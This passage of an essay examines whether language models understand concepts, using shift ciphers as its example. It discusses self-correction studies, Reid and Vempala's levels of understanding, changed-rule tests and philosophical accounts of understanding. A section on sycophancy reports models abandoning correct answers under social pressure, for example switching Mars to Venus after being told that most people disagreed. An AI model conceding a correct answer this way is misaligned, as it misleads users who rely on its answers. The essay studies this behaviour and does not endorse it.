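Both the boy and Hans gave right answers in front of an audience, but only the boy did any of the reasoning. A language model can't see its questioner, but the questioner's text can cue it as the head movement cued Hans. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" after every wrong answer and moves on after every right one is telling the model when to stop revising its answer. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) uses Hans as a warning to rule out simpler explanations before crediting an AI system with a human-like ability.

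### What a hint is worth

Information theory gives a rough way to measure hints. If all 25 shifts are equally likely, naming the right one supplies

log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits,

where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. The hint is worth less if the model already has a good guess. A model that gives rot-13 a probability of one half gains only one bit from hearing that it is right. A worked example can supply as much as the name, because anyone who sees that "fgnl" stands for "stay" can count thirteen places from f to s.

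"Wrong, try again" supplies much less. The first time, it rules out one shift in 25, which is worth about 0.06 bits. But these small hints add up. A guesser who tries the shifts in random order, without repeating any, finds the right one after an average of

(1 + 2 + … + 25) / 25 = 13 tries,

and has a 16% chance of finding it within four. If the questioner also says whether the guess was too high or too low, five tries are always enough.

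The number of bits in a hint doesn't fully measure how much it helps. Once the model knows the shift, only one message fits, so telling it to decode letter by letter adds no information about the answer. Yet this kind of prompt greatly improved GPT-4's decoding, even when the letters in the worked example were wrong. The questioner had decided how to split the task, which is part of knowing the procedure. Conversely, a model that can try all 25 shifts and recognise English doesn't need to be told the shift of an ordinary message.

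### Telling a model that it was wrong

Early research on self-correction often credited models with what the questioner contributed. Several teams reported that models improved when they reviewed their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that some of these teams had used the correct answers to decide when to stop asking for reviews. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. Without it, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 38.1% after one review, and GPT-4's fell from 82.0% to 79.5%.

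Blind guessing could produce most of GPT-3.5's gain. Each question has five options, and the model had up to two more tries. A guesser who knows that its answer is wrong, and never repeats an option, will correct

1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2

of its mistakes, which would raise 75.8% to 87.9%. Guessing can't explain the gain on school mathematics problems, though, where there were no options to choose from and GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

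Questioners can also add instructions that they left out at the start. In a writing task with set constraints, an earlier team's model improved from 44% to 67% after feedback. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and fell to 75.1% after reviewing its work.

In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested whether the content of feedback matters. They asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. When GPT-4 checked its own work, it produced a correct colouring at some stage in 40 of 100 problems but never recognised it as correct. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) extended the tests to other problems, including Blocksworld, in which the model plans how to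 rearrange stacks of blocks.

| Feedback to GPT-4 | Colouring | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| None, one answer | 16% | 40% |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 2% | 55% |
| A program reports only that an answer is wrong | 38% | 60% |
| A program names the first error | 37% | 87% |
| None, but a program picks any correct answer out of 15 | 40% | 68% |

In graph colouring, fifteen separate attempts did as well as any feedback, so GPT-4 gained nothing from learning where its errors were. The 2024 paper concludes that the gains came largely from having enough guesses. That conclusion doesn't fit the Blocksworld results, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above what fifteen attempts achieved, so GPT-4 must have used the content of the feedback. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) similarly concluded that models can correct a mistake when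 told where it is.

Newer models can often correct themselves without being told they are wrong, at least when answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to revisit their answers. On logic puzzles in which checking a solution is much easier than finding one, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and changed no correct answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from a hard reasoning test, it changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. A shift cipher is more like the logic puzzles, because a model can check its answer by enciphering it again.

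A model may also fail to correct an error that it could recognise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error),

and it averaged 64.5% across 14 models not trained to reason, while reasoning models showed little or none. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. The word contains no information about the problem, but every answer in the main tests was wrong, so these tests can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one. Tsui also tried errors that models had made naturally. When they saw those errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

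### Giving up a right answer

A questioner can also push a model away from the right answer. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that challenging models lowered their accuracy. This can happen with reasoning models too. In an example from *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Claude 4.5 correctly named Mars as the Red Planet, but changed its answer to Venus after being told that most people disagreed.

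It would be odd to conclude that Claude didn't know which planet is red. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found that reasoning models under pressure often kept writing steps that supported the right option but switched their final answers to a wrong one.

Models concede more often when they don't know the answer. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they could reliably solve, and in 35.5% of conversations about those they couldn't. Deferring is reasonable in the second case, even if the other person is wrong. At their maximum reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did not adopt an answer that was pushed on them in any of about 1,200 conversations.

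*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) also found that models were less likely to abandon right answers than wrong ones. They accepted an objection more often when it included fuller reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was correct. A wrong answer after a well-argued objection is therefore different evidence from a wrong answer after "Are you sure?"

Small changes in wording can distort these tests. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), small models seemed to abandon their answers 0.9% of the time after one version of an objection and 25% to 30% of the time after other versions meant to be equivalent. The other versions had left out a request to reconsider. In at least half of the apparent withdrawals, the model had instead disputed what the user said. For instance, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends.

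### Using a hint takes some ability

An answer given after a hint can still show some knowledge. The hint "It's rot-7" helps only someone who knows what a shift cipher is, and GPT-4 needed some knowledge of planning to use feedback about its first error in Blocksworld. Teachers call the gap between what pupils can do alone and what they can do with support the zone of proximal development. They learn about a pupil from how much help the pupil needs and whether that help carries over to the next problem.

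Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides applied this idea to ChatGPT-4, using the problem from the *Meno*. According to the University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly*, ChatGPT first doubled the square with algebra. It gave the geometrical solution only after the researchers said they were disappointed not to get an "elegant and exact" answer. ChatGPT could describe Plato's solution when they asked about it, so their complaint probably indicated which kind of answer they wanted rather than how to find one.

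The help didn't carry over well to other shapes. When asked to double a rectangle's area while keeping its proportions, ChatGPT returned to algebra, then wrongly claimed that no geometrical solution existed. The diagonals of squares drawn on the rectangle's two sides give the sides of the new rectangle, although the rectangle's own diagonal doesn't work. For a triangle, ChatGPT again began with algebra but found a geometrical solution after more prompting. This was a single conversation, so another might have gone differently.

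### A cipher dialogue with controls

Suppose a model has wrongly decoded "thypuly", which is "mariner" in rot-7. The questioner tells it to go letter by letter, and it gets the word right. To find out what the questioner contributed, an experimenter could write several versions of that instruction in advance and send each to a separate copy of the conversation.

| Next turn | What it adds |
|---|---|
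| "Please answer again." | Another attempt |
| "That is wrong. Please answer again." | News of an error |
| "Write out each letter, then the word." | A way to split the task |
| "Move each letter back seven places, one at a time." | The split and the rule |
| "Move each letter back eight places, one at a time." | The split and a false rule |

If the first version works as well as the third, the model only needed another attempt. A program should send these turns after both right and wrong answers, so that the choice of turn can't reveal the answer. Each version also needs several wordings, in case the model reacts to an incidental phrase. Benzon's conversations about justice and charity had no such fixed script.

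The false rule turns "thypuly" into "lzqhmdq". If the model points out that the message is in rot-7, it has detected the conflict, which is good evidence that it is using that rule. If it writes the letters of "lzqhmdq" and then answers "mariner", it has probably guessed the word or decoded it some other way. If it follows the instruction, the result is harder to interpret, because a pupil who understands the cipher might also do what the teacher said.

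The next message should use a different shift and an unlikely string, such as "inmczfh", which is "xcbrouw" encoded in rot-11. The model should receive it in the same session as the help, because an ordinary model doesn't retain the help after the session ends. But the model's answer to one string could affect its answer to the next, so the experimenter can copy the help into a separate session for each new string. Other sessions should present the same strings without the help, to show how many the model could already decode.

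Researchers have to run each version of the dialogue many times. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵), so a questioner who publishes only the best conversation can make it look competent. Even with 100 sessions per version, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points between two scores near 50% could be due to chance.

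## What would count as grasping the concept

Controls like these can separate a model's own work from the questioner's, but someone still has to decide what to ask. Decoding one word isn't enough to show that a model understands a cipher, because it may have memorised the letters involved. Requiring a perfect record would be too strict, since people who understand ciphers also make mistakes. Researchers have proposed standards between these extremes, but philosophers disagree about whether any of them measures understanding.

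### Five levels of understanding an algorithm

An algorithm is an exact procedure for getting from an input to an output, such as decoding a shift cipher. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala (2025) proposed a scale for how well a person or a model understands an algorithm. They define understanding by what it allows the person or model to do, so the same test can apply to both.

In their notation, f(x) is the correct output for an input x, and A is the algorithm that computes it. An entity E has a limited working memory and an internal method, A_E, which may differ from A.

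- **Level 1, execution.** E gets the right answer, A_E(x) = f(x), for every input that A can process within some fixed limits on memory and time.
- **Level 2, step-by-step evaluation.** E can also give the steps that A takes, for any input that fits in E's working memory.
- **Level 3, representation.** E meets levels 1 and 2 and can write A as code or as unambiguous instructions.
- **Level 4, exemplification and explanation.** E can find an input that makes A behave in a stated way, or report that none exists. It can also explain A to a particular audience.
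- **Level 5, extrapolation and counterfactual reasoning.** E can tell whether a changed algorithm gives the same output as A for every input, and can explain how the two differ.

Reid and Vempala class the first three levels as shallow learning, because a fixed script could reach them. They tested the scale with two standard algorithms. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two others, by dividing repeatedly and keeping the remainders. For 24 and 15 the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the answer is 3. The Ford–Fulkerson algorithm finds how much can flow through a network, by adding one path at a time.

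Reid and Vempala analysed 23 of 34 students on algorithms courses, 10 of them doctoral students and 13 undergraduates. Average scores fell from each question to the next, and the doctoral students did clearly better than the undergraduates only at levels 4 and 5. A scale of depth should produce this pattern, but the group was small. Reid and Vempala also left out students who said they didn't understand the algorithm, the people a test of understanding most needs to identify.

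GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored about the same, and both beat GPT-3.5 on every question. GPT-4 outscored the undergraduates at levels 3 to 5 and came close to the doctoral students, though they were clearly ahead at level 5. But the levels didn't get steadily harder for the models the way they did for the students. All the GPT models wrote nearly perfect code and did worse at working through examples, while the students found the code harder than the examples. Strictly, a model that writes flawless code but miscalculates hasn't reached level 3, since that level includes the two below it.

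Some of the models' failures were unlike anything the students did. One question asked for a network in which Ford–Fulkerson adds exactly six paths. Six of nine students described six parallel routes, and the other three didn't try. None of the GPT models' networks needed six paths. Another question asked, in effect, whether gcd(a, b, c) always equals gcd(gcd(a, b), gcd(b, c)), which it does. GPT-3.5 gave 8, 12 and 6 as a counterexample, correctly calculated that both sides equal 2, and declared the statement false. GPT-4 correctly identified its failed counterexamples but kept generating more, and its output sometimes ended in gibberish.

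The first two questions on Euclid's algorithm in Reid and Vempala's extended version (2024) both ask for every step and differ mainly in the size of the numbers. This leaves a gap in the test that matters for step-by-step prompting, because neither question tests whether a model can give only the answer, as a standard prompt requires.

### The levels applied to shift ciphers

Questions about a shift cipher can follow the same scale.

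| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| 1 | Decode "fdw" in rot-3. |
| 2 | Decode "qevmriv" in rot-4 and show what happens to each letter. |
| 3 | Write code that decodes any message in any shift. |
| 4, exemplification | Find a word that a shift turns into another word. |
| 4, explanation | Explain to a ten-year-old why rot-13 undoes itself. |
| 5, extrapolation | Does rot-5 followed by rot-8 always give the same result as rot-13? |
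| 5, counterfactual | What would change in an alphabet of 29 letters, like the Swedish one? |

One answer to the exemplification question is "cold", which becomes "frog" in rot-3. The next two answers follow from the arithmetic. If p is a letter's position, rot-5 followed by rot-8 gives

(p + 5 + 8) mod 26 = (p + 13) mod 26,

which is rot-13. Applying rot-13 again gives (p + 26) mod 26 = p, the original letter. In general, rot-n undoes itself only if 2n is a multiple of the number of letters. With 26 letters, 13 is the only such shift. With 29 letters there is none, because 29 is odd.

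Failing to find a pair like "cold" and "frog" is weak evidence of not understanding the cipher, because someone who understands it perfectly might search for a long time. It would be fairer to ask for a string in which every letter wraps round the alphabet when decoded. In rot-3 only a, b and c do this, so "cab" is an answer (it becomes "zxy"), and finding it doesn't take a large vocabulary.

A good explanation of why rot-13 undoes itself is also weak evidence, because most web pages about rot-13 include one. The question about Swedish is harder to answer from memory. GPT-4 tended to move letters the right distance in the wrong direction, which suggests that it would have struggled with this kind of question, since someone who understands why direction doesn't matter for rot-13 also understands that it matters for every other shift.

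### Changing a familiar rule

The question about Swedish changes one detail of a familiar procedure. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built eleven tests on this idea by taking tasks that models did well, such as addition and programming, and altering a background assumption. In base 9, for example, the digits stop at 8, so 27 + 35 makes 63 instead of 62. A chess test swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops.

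A model might fail such a test because it ignored the new rule, so each test came with a simple check. For base 9, Wu and colleagues asked which number follows another (20 follows 18). GPT-4 usually passed the checks but did much worse under the changed rules than under the normal ones. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, much as it decoded rot-13 better than rot-12. Giving it up to sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap on addition problems but didn't close it. Since GPT-4 mostly beat chance under the changed rules, Wu and colleagues concluded that it was partly reasoning and partly reciting.

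Later tests were more like ciphers. In a letter-string analogy, the model is given an example of one string changing and has to change another in the same way. Some researchers used a scrambled alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q. If "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "z t n j" should become "z t n r", because w follows k and r follows j. In a harder version the last letter moves two places, which is the same as applying rot-2 to one letter in an invented alphabet.

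In 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and models letter-string problems that included altered alphabets. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that people averaged 75.3% and GPT-4 45.2%. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that such problems also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which isn't part of making an analogy. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used the code to find each letter's position and did about as well as people.

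However, that comparison changed more than the counting. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from the written steps. A third version, with steps but no code, would have separated the effect of the steps from that of the code.

Newer models have less trouble with these problems. Long, Xu and Parhi tested five of them in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), without mentioning any code tool.

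| Model | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In the earlier research, people averaged 51.5% on the harder version. GPT-5.4 ran at a high reasoning setting and the other models at their defaults, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each one reasoned. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Qwen got only 3% of the harder problems right when asked to repair a sequence with one wrong letter. Every problem used the same scrambled alphabet, which was online by 2024, so the newer models may have seen it in training. Using a new scrambled alphabet for each problem would rule that out.

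*MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) generates fresh problems for each test. It changes school arithmetic in nine ways, for instance by making "+" mean multiplication or by adding a constant to every result. A model that ignored the changes would still score about 20%, because some answers stay the same (2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4). GPT-5 scored 83.7% when given only the rule and 87.7% when given only 512 examples. Most models, however, did better with the rule. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 71.4% with the rule and 47.3% with the examples.

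Much of the difficulty came from the operators' familiar meanings. After 512 examples in which familiar operators had new meanings, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B got 44.5% right, compared with 99.6% when meaningless capital letters replaced the operators. It could learn a new rule easily but had trouble suppressing the one it had already learned. People have similar trouble naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* also attributes a large drop in accuracy to recited knowledge. Its 7-billion-parameter model (2025) fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when rules contradicted known facts.

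A changed rule can also make the task harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this about base 11, which has an extra digit. *Absurd World* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by changing a task's rules while keeping its complexity the same. This is fairly easy with a cipher, because decoding rot-7 takes exactly as many moves in a scrambled alphabet as in the ordinary one. Anyone who knows the ordinary alphabet by heart will still be slower with the scrambled one, though.

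### Comparing models fairly with people

Wu and colleagues expected people to cope with changed rules if they had enough time, but they didn't test anyone. The 51.5% that people scored on the harder letter strings suggests that they find such problems difficult too, at least when solving six problems online in at most ten minutes for three dollars. Nobody would conclude from their mistakes that they didn't know what "two places later" means.

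*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what people can do. Claims about potemkins run this risk because no human group attempted the same tasks.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) recommends methods from research on infants and animals. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They evidently know more than their poor motor control lets them show. Chimpanzees can't speak, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar, which made a real difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees more likely.

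Firestone draws three rules from such work: give machines human limits, give people machine limits, and where neither is possible, give each a different task. One experiment used patterns of visual noise that image-recognition programs had labelled as objects such as a crossword puzzle. The programs could choose only from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the same list, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

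To test people on a cipher under a model's limits, we would ask them to decode "qevmriv" in their heads and say the whole word at once. They might also have to read it as two or three numbered chunks whose spellings they had memorised. Most people would probably fail, so GPT-4's failure with the standard prompt is weak evidence of how its grasp of the cipher compares with theirs. A test suited to both would let people use a pencil and let models write out their steps.

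Sometimes a difference remains after a fair test. Firestone gives the example of image networks that learned to tell whether one shape was inside another but could barely learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. Limits on what they could see or how they could answer couldn't explain this. GPT-4 may show such a difference with ciphers, where it tends to write seven correct letters and then give a different, likelier word. It no longer had to answer immediately, and the letters were already in the text. But people also misread unlikely words, and nobody has measured how often they would do so on this task.

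### Understanding as an ability

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. If it did, a person would need another rule for consulting the first one intelligently, and so on without end. For Ryle, a boy who can recite the rules of chess but can't follow them doesn't know how to play, while one who plays correctly may know how even if he can't state the rules. Knowing how is also more than habit, because it includes adapting to new situations.

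By this standard, GPT-4 didn't know how to decode rot-10 when it stated the rule and then got the letters wrong. Its success at rot-13 with the standard prompt looks like a habit, because it didn't extend to rot-12. But Ryle would not have discounted a model's reasoning because it was written out. He thought people learn to reason aloud before they learn to reason silently, so he had no reason to treat silent reasoning as the real kind. On his view, GPT-4's letter-by-letter decoding would count as a partial and unreliable ability.

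In Daniel Wilkenfeld's theory, which Reid and Vempala adopt, understanding something means having an internal representation of it that underlies one's ability and that one can modify to draw useful conclusions. A clerk who decodes with a letter table couldn't switch to Swedish, but someone who knows the formula could, by changing 26 to 29.

Changed-rule tests roughly measure this kind of grasp. Qwen2.5 72B's results suggest that it could form a representation of a new operator but couldn't easily modify its representation of "+". Reid and Vempala diagnose a similar problem in the GPT models that never found a network with six paths. They think the students found one by manipulating the idea of parallel paths, without running the algorithm in their heads.

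Critics of ability accounts object that a system could have the ability for the wrong reason. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table. A model could memorise all 650 letter pairs, so the objection has some force for level 1 questions but much less for questions about new alphabets.

### Form without meaning

John Searle's "Chinese room" (1980) is the best-known argument that no ability of this kind is enough. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to match the shapes and pass back fluent answers. The person understands no Chinese, and Searle argued that a computer running a program doesn't either, because it also handles symbols only by their shape. Some critics reply that the whole room, including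 the book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese.

On Searle's view, a model could pass all five levels without understanding shift ciphers. But his thought experiment is less persuasive when the concept is a rule for handling symbols. Suppose the book tells the person to replace each shape with the one seven places earlier in a list. The person wouldn't know that the shapes were letters or what the messages were about, but would soon understand the cipher. Searle could fairly reply that the person learns the cipher only because they already understand the English instructions, and that a computer doesn't understand them.

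Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually involves something outside language. A system trained only on text has access only to the words. In their example, an octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. It can make small talk, but when an islander facing a bear asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it can't give useful advice.

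This argument applies better to the word "mariner" than to rot-4. Knowing what a mariner is arguably requires some contact with ships or people, but a shift cipher relates one string of letters to another, and web pages often show both. Bender and Koller also argue that a model trained only on computer programs couldn't learn to run them, but they specify that its training includes no sample inputs and outputs. Texts about ciphers contain many such samples. Reid and Vempala similarly suggest that a computer might observe an algorithm in full through code and examples.

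According to conceptual-role theories, a concept gets its content from its connections to other concepts and from the inferences people draw with it, so meaning need not come from outside. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended such a view of language models in 2022. The concept of rot-13, for example, connects to "half of 26", "undoes itself" and "rot-5 followed by rot-8". On this view, a model has the concept to the extent that it makes these connections reliably. GPT-4o's failed rhyme would be a missing connection between a rule and the choice of a word. The main difficulty is deciding which connections are essential, since no two people make exactly the same ones.

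### Rules that no finite test can settle

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to count in twos. The pupil does it correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and sincerely believes that this is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke developed the puzzle in 1982. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. All their answers fit addition, but they also fit another operation, "quus":

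x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Nothing in their past answers shows which operation they meant. Asking them to state the rule doesn't help, because their words could also have a deviant meaning.

Even with a shift cipher, where a tester can check every letter at every shift, no test can cover every message, because messages can be any length. A model's answers might fit a rule that matches rot-7 for the first thousand letters and shifts letters by eight places after that.

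Telling which rule a model is following becomes a practical problem in long tasks. If a model makes its first mistake in the Tower of Hanoi after 100 correct moves, calling it a slip assumes that the model was following the right rule. Kripke raised this objection to the idea that a person's dispositions determine which rule they are following. People are disposed to make mistakes, and we can't call something a mistake unless we already know which rule they meant. The distinction between competence and performance has the same problem. Removing a demand, for example by letting the model write out its steps, can make it more plausible that the mistake was a slip, or that the model had the wrong rule, but it can't prove either.

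Kripke took Wittgenstein to answer that no fact about a person in isolation determines whether they are adding. We say that someone is adding if their answers agree with ours often enough and other people can correct them when they don't. A language model could meet this standard for shift ciphers, at least within a conversation. For most shifts, GPT-4's answers in 2023 agreed with people's too rarely to meet it.

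O'Brien and colleagues ran into a version of the puzzle when they found that some answers they had marked wrong followed from a different rule that also fitted the examples. Counting these answers as correct raised GPT-5's score by up to 59 percentage points when it had seen one example, but barely raised scores with sixteen or more. Sixteen examples can't exclude every rival rule, but they excluded nearly all the rivals that the models proposed, and keystones work for people for much the same reason.

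### Looking inside the model

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for understanding in a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding.

A model understands a concept when it has one internal feature for that concept, however the input presents it, and that feature affects what the model does. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. When researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge.

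State-of-the-world understanding means the model connects features into facts and, at best, keeps them up to date. Othello-GPT is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of every square from its internal activity. When they altered that internal record, the model chose moves legal only on the altered board.

Principled understanding means that the model replaces many memorised facts with a compact mechanism that produces them all. The main example uses the arithmetic of a shift cipher. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers mod 113. It memorised its training examples and at first failed on new ones, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it got almost all of those right as well. The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number a as an angle, 360° × a / 113, and to add angles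 using the rules

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

With a modulus of 26 instead of 113, a shift of one letter is a turn of about 13.8°. Rot-5 is a turn of about 69° and rot-8 is a turn of about 111°. Together they make 180°, which is rot-13, and applying rot-13 again returns each letter to where it started. GPT-4's uneven accuracy across shifts suggests that it didn't rely on such a mechanism.

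GPT-4 may still have had such a mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that models run several mechanisms side by side, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59, and that a shortcut may determine the answer. Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, when simpler methods may have been enough. A model could therefore have a general method for ciphers and still answer rot-13 problems from memory.

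Nanda's network also shows that a model can contain a principle without having the abilities that usually go with it. The network has the kind of mechanism that Beckmann and Queloz place highest, but it can only output sums. It can't list its steps, write code, explain itself or switch to mod 26, so it would reach only level 1 on Reid and Vempala's scale.

### Where the accounts agree

In a 2023 review of the debate, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggest that there may be different kinds of understanding. People rely on concepts, which let them generalise from few examples, while language models draw on statistical patterns in far more text than anyone could read. Mitchell and Krakauer propose studying what each kind is good for. Reid and Vempala's results fit the idea of different kinds of understanding, since code was easier than worked examples for the GPT models and harder for the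 students. But different performance limits could also produce different patterns of errors, so the results don't establish a different kind of understanding.

None of these accounts treats a correct definition as sufficient. Ryle would ask whether the model can use it, a conceptual-role theorist would ask what the model can infer from it, and Beckmann and Queloz would ask what mechanism produced it. Kripke's sceptic can reinterpret the model's words, and Searle holds that no amount of correct text is enough.

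None of these accounts requires the model to answer without written steps, either. The person in Searle's room could use pencil and paper, and Reid and Vempala build a limited working memory into their definitions. So failing with a standard prompt but succeeding with a step-by-step prompt doesn't show that a model lacks the concept, whichever account is right.

Most of the accounts would also give the most weight to the same experiment, in which the tester invents an alphabet, states a shift, has the model decode unlikely strings, and asks what follows from the rule. Success would show Ryle's adaptability, Wilkenfeld's manipulable representation, and several of the connections that conceptual-role theorists look for. It would also give Beckmann and Queloz a reason to look for a general mechanism. It couldn't answer Kripke's sceptic, but it would exclude many rival rules, including a memorised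 table of the ordinary alphabet. Searle could accept these results, and those of any further cipher test, as facts about what the program does and still deny that it understands.
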